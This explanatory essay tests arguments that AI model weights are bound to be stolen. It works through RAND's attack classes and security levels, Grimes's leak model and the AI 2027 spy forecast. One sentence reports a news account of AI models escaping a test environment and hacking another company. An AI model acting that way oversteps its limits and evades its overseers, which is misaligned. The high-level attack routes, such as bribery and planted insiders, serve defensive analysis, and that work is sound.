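# Do small chances of theft add up to certainty? Cumulative-probability arguments about AI model weights

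## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

A trained AI model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Many of the companies that build the most capable models keep the weights secret and sell only the model's answers to customers' questions, which they compute on their own servers.

People often argue that the secrecy of model weights cannot last. Any one employee is very unlikely to steal the weights, any one stored copy is very unlikely to leak, and any one year will probably pass without a theft. But a large AI company has thousands of employees, many copies and years of exposure ahead of it, so they conclude that a theft is almost certain eventually. The formula behind this reasoning is simple and correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the numbers and assumptions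 that go into it.

### What a thief gains, and why so many people have access

Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) call them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. The full text (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief needs little more than computing power and some knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal.

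The loss is also permanent. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing, and no later action by the owner deletes the thief's copy. The company can change every password and dismiss the culprit, and the thief can still run the model, or copy it again for others. The usual safeguards go too: the company no longer sees what users ask, and a thief can retrain the model to drop the refusals its developer trained into it. That is why the argument asks about the chance of *at least one* theft and takes no interest in how many there are. (The value of the stolen copy can fade as better models appear, so a permanent loss need not be a permanently important one.)

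A company can't simply lock its model weights away, because it needs to use them. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own machines and staff. Companies also make further copies on purpose, such as backups, and others accumulate by accident, such as intermediate versions left over from training and temporary copies that researchers meant to delete. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, said in August 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He granted that these companies do, in some sense, need to give access to hundreds of people who develop the models, run the infrastructure, or study the models' inner workings.

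### Per employee, per replica, per year

Nevo gave the per-employee form of the argument in the same interview, published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He argued that no head of an AI company has 50 employees and can be 98% confident that each of them would not steal the weights, given what the weights are worth and what bribery, extortion or ideology can do. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that all of them stay honest would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% (Nevo says 37%). That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak from a small group of highly trusted people. Nevo called the estimate "somewhat simplistic" but still useful. The AI 2027 scenario includes a related calculation for spies among laboratory staff.

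Nevo counts people, while the per-replica form of the argument counts replicas, which are stored or running copies of the weights. A company that serves millions of users keeps many. If each has some small chance of being stolen, each additional replica adds to the risk. Nevo and colleagues list extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route and point out that one neglected copy can undo otherwise thorough protection.

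In the per-year form of the argument, the company as a whole faces some chance of theft each year, and the risk accumulates over the years. The attackers' persistence matters more in this form than the number of employees. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 well-staffed operations a year, and a company that fends off this year's attempt faces another next year.

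These are three ways of dividing the same risk, so adding their results together would count the same theft more than once. For example, a spy who uses an employee's account to copy a replica in March would appear in all three counts.

### The formula

Call the chance that a single unit (a person, a replica or a year) leads to a theft p, and the number of units N. One unit passes without a theft with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, meaning that the compromise of one tells you nothing about whether another is compromised, the chance that all of them pass safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

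P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A simpler version makes the behaviour easier to see. One can write (1 − p)^N as e^(N·ln(1 − p)), and for small p the logarithm ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

P ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

In Nevo's example, pN is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the approximation gives 63.2%, while the exact probability is 63.6%. For smaller p, the two are practically identical.

Under the approximation, the total depends only on the product pN. When pN is well below 1, the total is close to pN, so small chances add. When pN reaches 3, the total passes 95%, and further units hardly change it. A large N alone therefore does not make theft likely. If each of a company's 5,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a theft, the yearly total is 99.3%. At 1 in 10,000 it is 39%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 5%. These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrations and not estimates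 of any real firm.

Most people would call all three of those values of p "a small chance". Nobody can tell by intuition whether an average employee poses a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, yet theft within the year is nearly certain at the first rate and unlikely at the second. Solving the formula for p shows that, to hold the total risk to 5%, a company can accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000 from each person if it gives 50 people access, but only about 1 in 100,000 if it gives 5,000 people access.

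Adding years raises the probability of theft in the same way as adding people. If conditions stay constant, the probability of at least one theft over T years is 1 − e^(−λT), where λ, the hazard rate, is the expected number of thefts per year. For the 5,000 staff, with an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 per person, λ is 0.05 and the probability over ten years is 39%, the same as for one year at 1 in 10,000.

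The units need not all carry the same risk. With unequal chances, the exponent becomes the sum of the individual p's, and a few exposed people can account for most of it. Suppose that only 50 of the 5,000 employees can read the weights and each carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, while each of the others carries a risk of 1 in a million because they would first have to break in. The chance of at least one theft is then 5.3%, compared with 99.3% when everyone on the payroll carries the 1 in 1,000 risk. The headcount in the argument should therefore be the number of people with a realistic path to the weights, since using the whole payroll can be badly misleading.

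### What the formula takes for granted

Reasoning this way from "small chances" to "almost certain" requires assuming that p is known and constant and that units fail independently. Each assumption can be wrong, and some errors make the answer too high while others make it too low.

Nevo's 2% is a degree of doubt, reflecting how sure an executive could be about a colleague. It does not follow that 2 in 100 such colleagues steal weights, and the figure has no time attached, so it could describe a year or a career. When p is uncertain, the total chance of theft is an average over the possible values of p, and it rises towards certainty more slowly than compounding the first year's chance would suggest. If 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 seem equally likely for the 5,000 staff, the chance of a theft in the first year is 48%. Over two years it is 58%, rather than the 73% that compounding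 would give, because a first year without a theft is evidence that p is one of the lower values.

The calculation assumes that the chances of theft are independent, but employees share managers, screening procedures and computer systems, and replicas often share an administrator, so a single stolen key can expose many replicas at once. Defenders also rely on independence when they stack protective layers that an attacker must defeat in turn. If each layer fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in a hundred and eight fail together one time in a hundred million, but only if the failures are independent. In the interview Nevo warned that an attacker who holds 50 or 100 "zero-days" (software flaws that the defender does not yet know about) poses a very big challenge to this kind of defence. An analyst has to argue for independence in each case, because it would be odd to assume it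 for employees, where it raises the estimated risk, and then doubt it for layers, where it lowers the risk.

If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the exponent is the sum of the yearly rates, which can stay small even over infinitely many years. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and halves every year as security improves. The rates then add up to 1, and the chance of a theft never exceeds about 63%, however long one waits. Theft is therefore certain in the long run only if the hazard rate does not fall fast enough. The rate may also rise as models become more valuable and attackers more capable.

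### What survives without independence

Some of the arithmetic needs no assumption about how the units are related. The total can never be lower than the largest single probability, since if the riskiest employee steals the weights then somebody has. And it can never be higher than the sum of all the probabilities, a result that mathematicians call the union bound or Boole's inequality:

largest p ≤ P ≤ sum of all p (or 1, if the sum is greater)

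Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of stealing the weights. The chance of at least one theft is then between 10% and 20%, depending on how the two risks are related. It is 10% if the same event would lead both to steal, such as a threat against a family they both belong to. It is 20% if either might steal but never both, and 19% if the risks are independent.

The table applies the bounds to the 5,000 staff over one year.

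| Yearly risk per person | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 39% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 4.9% | 5% |

The upper bound helps a defender. A company that could show that its individual risks sum to 5% would know that the total risk is at most 5%, however those risks are related. The lower bound gives very little support to the alarming version of the argument. In Nevo's example, the 50 individual risks guarantee a total of only at least 2%, and the 64% figure depends on assuming independence. An argument for near-certainty therefore needs a claim about how the units' failures are related, in addition to small chances and large numbers.

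### RAND's framework

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from a study by Nevo and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and reviewed several hundred written sources. They identified 38 distinct attack routes, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-in, and found that most had been used successfully against real targets. They concluded that a weakness to "just one" of the routes is enough, in most cases, to compromise an organisation.

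This is the compounding argument again, applied to attack routes. The study makes it more precise by sorting attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should withstand.

| Attack class | Typical resources | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
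| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer means but real access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

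Companies set out to stop their own employees from stealing weights only at SL3, although the study names insiders as one of the biggest risks at SL2. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

The study also contains the closest thing in print to a table of values for p. It scores each of the 38 routes from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 5 means more than 80%, and the scores in between cover bands of 20 percentage points. Bribery gets a 1 for amateurs, a 4 for crime syndicates and insiders, and a 5 for the strongest states. Placing a spy among the job candidates gets a 1 for syndicates, a 3 for standard state operations and a 5 for top-priority ones. Exploiting an extra, less secure copy gets a 5 even for standard state operations.

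Putting these numbers into the formula gives an absurd result, even with only the bottom of each band. For amateurs, three routes score 3 (at least 40%), seven score 2 (at least 20%), and the other 28 count as zero. If the routes are independent, a hobbyist with $1,000 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.6³ × 0.8⁷) of stealing a leading company's weights.

The calculation misreads the table's scores. "Success" in the table means that the attack directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several further steps remain. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. Each score is for a single operation by whichever actor in the class is most capable of that attack. It covers the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. The scores are also a rounded "center of mass"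 of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers and about methods outside ordinary computer security, including human spying. The table can therefore help a company decide which attacks to defend against, but it doesn't give a yearly probability of theft. Nevo and colleagues do note that where many attempts are likely, the chance that one succeeds is higher than the score for a single operation.

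Their advice would lower both N and p. To lower N, they urge companies to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to access them. To lower p for everyone who keeps access, they recommend hardening the software through which staff use the weights, so that an employee could run the model or compute statistics on it without being able to copy it. How far to cut access was among the most disputed points in the interviews. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Hardened interfaces make this dispute less important, because a person who can use the weights but cannot copy them adds much less to the cumulative probability of theft.

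### Since 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind the models, with 44 attack routes and five matching levels. The per-employee argument is stronger for these insights than for weights. A set of weights runs to terabytes, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size, but an insight may fit into a short conversation.

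Some of the work that the 2024 study recommended to protect weights remains to be done. It recommended confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip that runs them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first.

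The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked after developers gave copies to outsiders, but those developers were not guarding them closely. The finding still appears to hold in early December 2026. Two related incidents made the news this year, but neither is a confirmed theft of weights. In July the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). In September three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one's own model on another model's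 answers, which captures some of that model's abilities without its weights.

This record is hard to reconcile with the argument's higher numbers. If "hundreds" of people had access in 2024, cautiously read as 200, then a 2% risk from each gives a 98% chance of a leak at a single company. Several companies were in that position, and no such theft has come to light. Perhaps 2% is far too high a rate for trusted employees, or perhaps some tried to steal the weights and failed. Thefts may also have happened without anyone outside knowing. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about. The lack of known thefts is therefore decent evidence against a high rate of theft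 by people who publish or sell what they take, but much weaker evidence against theft by a foreign intelligence service that would keep the weights to itself.

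## A published model of how large secrets leak

Nevo's 2% expressed how far an executive could trust a colleague. A rate taken from real events would be firmer, and the best-known attempt to find one comes from a paper about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a faked moon landing or a hidden cancer cure could stay secret, given how many people would have to keep quiet. David Robert Grimes was then a physicist working in cancer research at the University of Oxford. Readers soon applied his argument to data security. When Schneier shared the paper on his security blog in March 2016, in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, one commenter wrote that "you can kiss confidentiality good bye" for patient records in Britain's National Health Service, because more than 1,000 people could see them.

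### The equations

Grimes assumes that members of the group generally try to keep the secret, that leaks are rare and independent, and that one leak from any member, deliberate or accidental, ends the secrecy. He leaves out discovery by outsiders. The chance L of at least one leak within t years then follows the formula for a constant hazard rate, with φ, the expected number of leaks per year, in place of λ:

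L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To get φ from the group's size N and each person's yearly chance p of leaking, Grimes writes

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A cover-up that needs constant work has to replace the people it loses, so N stays fixed and L climbs steadily towards 1. A one-off event needs no new recruits, and the group shrinks as its members die. For that case Grimes uses a Gompertz curve, a standard description of human mortality in which the death rate rises exponentially with age:

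N(t) = N₀ · exp[(α/β)(1 − e^(β(t + tₑ)))]

Here N₀ is the starting number, tₑ is the members' average age at the time of the event, and the constants α = 0.0001 and β = 0.085 approximate human lifespans.

Grimes put this shrinking N(t) straight into the formula for L, which was a mistake. The formula multiplies the current leak rate by all the years that have passed, as though the group had always been as small as it is now. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40 and a p of 5 in a million, his curve rises to 38% after 29 years and then falls. But the chance that a secret has already come out can't go down. The correct method adds up the changing rate over time:

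L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

With this equation the curve for the same 5,000 people never falls, and it levels off at about 56% once they have all died.

A reader pointed out the error on the journal's site three days after publication. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) compared the falling curves to a medical study in which "dead patients spring back into life". Grimes called the observation "excellent and helpful". In his formal notice, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), he adopted the integral and said that the conclusions stand because he had calculated them for groups of constant size. The original paper had put the 5% mark for a shrinking group at around 650 people, but the corrected equation gives about 1,328 people for a 5% chance within ten years.

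### Three exposed secrets

An AI company replaces the staff it loses, so the constant-group version of the model applies here, and its results depend on p. Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. PRISM was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama for decades and withheld penicillin even after it was known to cure the disease; Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before he went public in 1998.

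History gives the date on which each secret came out, but not how likely it was to come out by then. Grimes assumed that the chance had reached at least one half. Setting L to one half makes tφ equal to ln 2, or 0.693, which gives a minimum for p:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, he used figures of 30,000 people and six years. These imply 0.116 expected leaks a year from the whole agency, or about 4 a year per million people. The last two columns of the table use the basic formula to apply each of his three rates to an imaginary AI company with 5,000 staff.

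| Secret | People | Years | Leaks per million people per year | 5,000 staff, one year | 5,000 staff, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 2.0% | 18% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 2.1% | 19% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 71% | over 99.9% |

Grimes used the lowest rate for all his main results. At that rate, the company would reach even odds of a leak after 34 years, so the best-known formal version of the per-person argument does not make a leak near-certain on any timescale that matters to an AI developer. At the FBI rate, a leak in the first year is more likely than not.

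Grimes chose the low figure to favor the conspirators, because if even people this discreet could not keep a secret, less discreet people couldn't either. But when the question is whether model weights are safe, a deliberately low p is optimistic, so 2% a year is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

The inputs are also rough, as Grimes acknowledged. The figure of 30,000 for the NSA is its entire staff. The figure of 6,700 is the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, because he could not find historical numbers for the division that ran the study. At the FBI, only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal, but Whitehurst also complained about other forensic work, so Grimes counted 500 forensic staff. He measured the FBI case from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing his letters. Measuring from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would have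 cut the FBI rate to about 21 per million.

### Where the limit of 1,000 people comes from

The paper's abstract states that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". At 4.09 leaks per million, a group of 1,000 takes about 12.5 years to reach a 5% chance of exposure, about 170 years to reach 50%, and more than 700 years to reach 95%.

The claim depends on a change of threshold. When Grimes calculates how long the moon-landing hoax and the other famous alleged conspiracies could stay secret, he counts a secret as lost once the chance of exposure passes 95%. When he calculates how large a group can be, he requires that chance to stay below 5%. That limit allows 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 838 for fifteen. A 5% limit is sensible for a cautious plotter or a security team, but a group just over it still has an almost 95% chance of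 keeping its secret. The abstract's wording would fit the FBI rate much better, because at that rate 1,000 people would reach even odds of exposure in about three years.

Some publicity for the result presented a 5% risk of exposure as likely or certain exposure. According to the University of Oxford's press release *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), a one-off cover-up is "likely to be blown" with more than 650 accomplices, the number at which Grimes had calculated a 5% risk. The Independent's *Faked Moon landing would have been exposed in four years, scientist concludes* reported that a plot of more than 2,521 people could stay covert "no longer than five years", although in the model a plot of that size has a 95% chance of lasting five years.

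### A leak rate that cannot exceed one a year

The correction doesn't fix a second error, which affects the constant group. Grimes defines φ as the expected number of leaks per year, but his formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the *probability* of at least one leak in a year. That probability can't exceed 1, but a group may well produce two or ten leaks a year. The expected number is very nearly pN.

NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 shows the difference. Multiplying it by 4.09 in a million gives 1.68 expected leaks a year. Grimes's expression turns this into 0.81, which he then uses as the rate. Reaching 95% requires about 3.0 expected leaks (e^(−3) is roughly 0.05), and dividing 3.0 by 0.81 gives his published answer of 3.68 years. Dividing 3.0 by 1.68 instead gives 1.78 years. His equations also contradict each other about the first year, when the chance of a leak is 81% according to φ but 56%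 according to L.

| Group | People | Time to 95%, Grimes's equation | Time to 95%, rate of pN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.17 years | 1.03 years |
| Faked moon landing | 411,000 | 3.68 years | 1.78 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, two health agencies | 22,000 | 34.8 years | 33.3 years |
| AI company (illustration) | 5,000 | 148 years | 146 years |

Because φ never exceeds one a year, the chance of a leak in the model takes at least three years to reach 95%, however large the group. For a secret known to everyone on Earth, the model gives three years, while the correct rate gives less than an hour.

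The model's ceiling on the leak rate depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same expression but counts in weeks, which raises the ceiling from one leak a year to one a week. With 886,640 drug-company employees, the chance of a leak reaches 95% in 45 weeks. The yearly version would give about 3.1 years for the same employees.

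Fixing the error would strengthen Grimes's case against the giant hoaxes, because they would fail sooner than he calculated, but it would barely change the result for a company of 5,000.

### Three cases, all of them exposed

The science writer Martin Robbins joined the discussion on the journal's site and also wrote an essay, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017). He argued that without the faulty treatment of shrinking groups, the paper has only a standard probability curve with guessed numbers in it. In nmrqip's thread, the economist Richard Tol added that the harder problem, in which rates change over time, already had a textbook solution in the survival models that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. Anything new in the paper was therefore in its data, and Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris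 Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that applying old mathematics to a new subject is a legitimate contribution, and that having three estimates of p is better than having none.

The most serious gap in the data is that Grimes's sample includes only exposed secrets, since a secret that nobody has exposed can't appear on anyone's list. Medical researchers avoid this problem when they use survival models to study how long patients live. They count the years of patients who are still alive when a study ends, because leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

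Counting secrets that never leaked could greatly lower the estimated leak rate, but nobody knows how many there are. If the rate is constant, the standard estimate is the number of leaks divided by the total person-years of secrecy. Grimes's three cases supply 3 leaks in 350,500 person-years, or 8.6 per million, about double his figure. If, for each exposed secret, nine others of the same size held for just as long, the estimate falls to 0.86 per million, and the ten-year risk for 5,000 staff falls from 35% to 4%.

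Grimes accepted that his sample might make p too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than offset this. He pointed out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly, but Watergate is also an exposed secret, so it can't help measure the bias.

The rate also depends on who is counted. Robbins suggested that hundreds of people, or even just tens, might have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the same history gives 409 leaks per million informed people, a hundred times Grimes's figure. Whoever uses the rate has to count people the same way as whoever estimated it, because multiplying a payroll-based rate by a short access list would make almost any company look safe. For 200 employees with real access to a model's weights, the rate based on the NSA's whole payroll gives a yearly risk of 0.08%, while the rate based on 300 informed people gives 8%.

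Two philosophers have questioned whether the three cases fit the model. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that the people who exposed the secrets had discovered wrongdoing and were not conspirators who broke their silence. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, fairly replies that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, which is also the sense of "insider" that matters for weights.

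Hagen's own objection about Tuskegee is stronger. Grimes counted from 1947 because he judged that withholding penicillin made the study unethical from then on, but the deception began in 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the rate to 2.6 per million. Hagen considers this one case enough to refute the paper, since thousands of people had supposedly kept a secret for four decades. The case counts more against the paper's abstract than against its equations, which give a group of 6,700 about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years at Grimes's rate of 4.09 per million.

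### Telling a secret and copying a file

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen, so p can't be estimated directly from such thefts. Using a rate from whistleblowers instead requires accounting for how telling a secret differs from stealing a very large file. Some of the differences make theft more likely than whistleblowing, and others make it less likely.

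Copying weights is harder than telling a secret, partly because a company can watch for such a large transfer. Employees also lose access to the weights when they leave the job, whereas someone who knows a secret can still tell it years later. And a company can divide access much more finely than it can divide knowledge. One of Schneier's commenters cited the Manhattan Project, which employed around 129,000 people to build the atomic bomb. A magazine estimated in 1945 that only a few dozen of them knew the project's full meaning. Grimes later replied to this kind of objection that compartments fail in science because outside researchers check one another's claims. That reply doesn't apply to weights, because nobody outside an AI company checks them.

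On the other hand, a thief does not need anyone to believe them. Grimes assumed that any leak ends a secret, but Hagen describes several that did not. In 2006 the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also disclosed relevant information. Little happened until Snowden supplied proof. The calibration therefore omits disclosures that the public ignored. A single successful copy of model weights is a complete loss, whether or not anybody hears of it.

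The motives differ as well. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst acted against something they thought wrong, so we can infer little from them about how many people would take a bribe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, misguided ideology and espionage for foreign adversaries among the reasons an insider might turn on an AI company. It adds that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues report that states seek access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and through remote job applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images. Grimes's model doesn't account for planted employees, who take the job in order to steal, because it gives every member the same small chance of a leak each year. The risk from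 planted employees depends on how many the company has hired and what they can access, and we can't estimate either from a leak rate based on whistleblowers.

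## The AI 2027 forecast of spies among lab staff

In *Security Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean tried to estimate how many employees of the leading AI companies are secretly leaking to a rival state. Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, wrote the forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development from 2025 through 2027 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027. The scenario uses invented names for the leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

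### Staff, spies and a 95% standard

Dean added a numerical test to RAND's five security levels. A company meets Weights Security Level 3, for example, if it has a 95% chance of defeating a crime syndicate or insider who tries to steal its best model's weights in under two months. Level 5 requires the same chance against the strongest states. If a company only just meets the 95% standard, each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success. With a new, independent attempt every two months, the company would have a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year.

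Dean judged that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with model weights in their daily research, which made it hard to defend against insiders.

His count of spies uses a different group of people. He calls employees "privileged" if they have authorised access to more than a tenth (roughly a page of text) of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Privileged employees are "compromised" if they are actively leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion. Neither definition refers to weights. Both groups number about 1,000 in December 2024, but they need not be the same people. For example, an engineer who maintains servers might be able to copy a replica without knowing the latest research ideas.

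The table gives Dean's figures for OpenBrain. The last column applies the basic formula to the share in each row, assuming independence.

| Date | Privileged staff | Compromised staff | Share | Chance of at least one spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 95% |
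| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 63% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Dean expected the share of spies to rise through 2026 as governments paid more attention to AI, and then to stay roughly level as China tried harder and the company tightened security. In the forecast, cutting privileged staff from 2,000 to 300 reduces the number of spies from 20 to 3, as a random cut would on average. The later cuts remove more spies than random cuts would. Dean predicted that the last spy would lose access when the staff shrank from 200 to 100. A random cut would keep that spy half the time, so the zero in the last row requires the company to find the spy or be lucky. If the share stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one spy would be 87% among 200 people and 63% among 100.

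The cuts also depend on AI taking over most of the research, so their timing depends on how fast AI improves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, used an outside estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Neither comparison tests the number of spies. The forecast puts about 20 spies at the leading American company now, in December 2026, but the public has no way to check that number.

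### Two small polls

Dean drew some of his estimates from two anonymous polls of security professionals at events run by FAR.Labs, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley, California.

At a workshop in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered a poll. Of these, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% is the share who agreed, not the probability of theft, since someone who put the chance at 55% and someone who put it at 99% would both agree. In the same poll, 17 of the 27 agreed that no company would reach SL5 unless the US government helped and the law required or strongly encouraged it. Only six thought that a government effort with a budget above $100 billion could reach SL5 in under six months.

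The second poll, held online in January 2025, had ten participants and a 90% response rate. Participants estimated the chance that 200 top AI researchers in a government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. The group's estimate was 51% for an American project and 32% for a Chinese one.

Dean cites the 51% when he writes that at least one compromised person among OpenBrain's last 200 privileged staff "seems likely", but 51% is close to even odds. The question also covers spies from any foreign country, whereas his compromised employees leak only to the rival side. If each person is compromised independently, a 51% chance of at least one spy among 200 people implies that about 0.36% of staff are spies, roughly a third of Dean's peak rate. Nine or ten answers are too few to settle which rate is more accurate,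 and people who attend AI security events may worry more about spies than other experts do.

### Checking the Manhattan Project figure

Dean writes that his starting share of 0.5% is "roughly consistent" with the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees, which would mean five spies. He does not name the spies or cite a source.

The best place to check is Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, count four Soviet spies there: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician trained in electrical engineering. The Los Alamos National Laboratory lists the same four.

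The number of staff is less certain. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to chart the workforce of the project's contractors. Los Alamos is a very small part of the chart, with a couple of thousand people at most. But the chart counts only contractors' employees, so it leaves out Greenglass and Seborer, who were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment. The detachment supplied the laboratory with technically trained men and grew to about 1,800 by August 1945.

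The rest of the Manhattan Project had more spies and far more staff. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, adds the physicists Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, who worked on a reactor in Canada. It also describes five unidentified sources, including a stranger who left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in 1944. With the four at Los Alamos, that makes eleven, if none of the unidentified sources is someone already counted.

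| Group | Spies | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's 1,000 most important employees | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Los Alamos, contractors' staff only | 4 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Los Alamos, with the engineer detachment | 4 | 3,800 | 0.1% |
| Whole project at its peak | 11 | 125,310 | 0.009% |

Dean's figure is therefore two and a half to five times the share at Los Alamos. He might defend it by counting only the most important people, but of the four spies, only Fuchs, who worked in the Theoretical Division, clearly fits that description. Hall was a junior scientist, and the other two held low Army ranks. A list ordered by seniority might include Fuchs alone, which would make the share 0.1%. Access is a better guide than seniority to what a spy can steal, and Spivey (2025), in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*, notes that detachment members with white badges could enter the most restricted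 areas. A list ordered by access could include all four spies, but it would also include many more of their colleagues.

Los Alamos may have had more spies than the four now known. Wartime security officers caught none of those four. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, the public learned about Hall in 1995, and Seborer's espionage stayed hidden in FBI files for some seventy years. The FBI first heard of it in 1954, eight years after he left the laboratory. A fifth spy would match Dean's count of five, but the rate would still be lower than Dean's because the laboratory had more than 1,000 people. If 0.1% to 0.2% of staff are spies, the range the record supports, the chance of at least one among 1,000 staff is between 63% and 86%, compared with 99.3% at Dean's rate.

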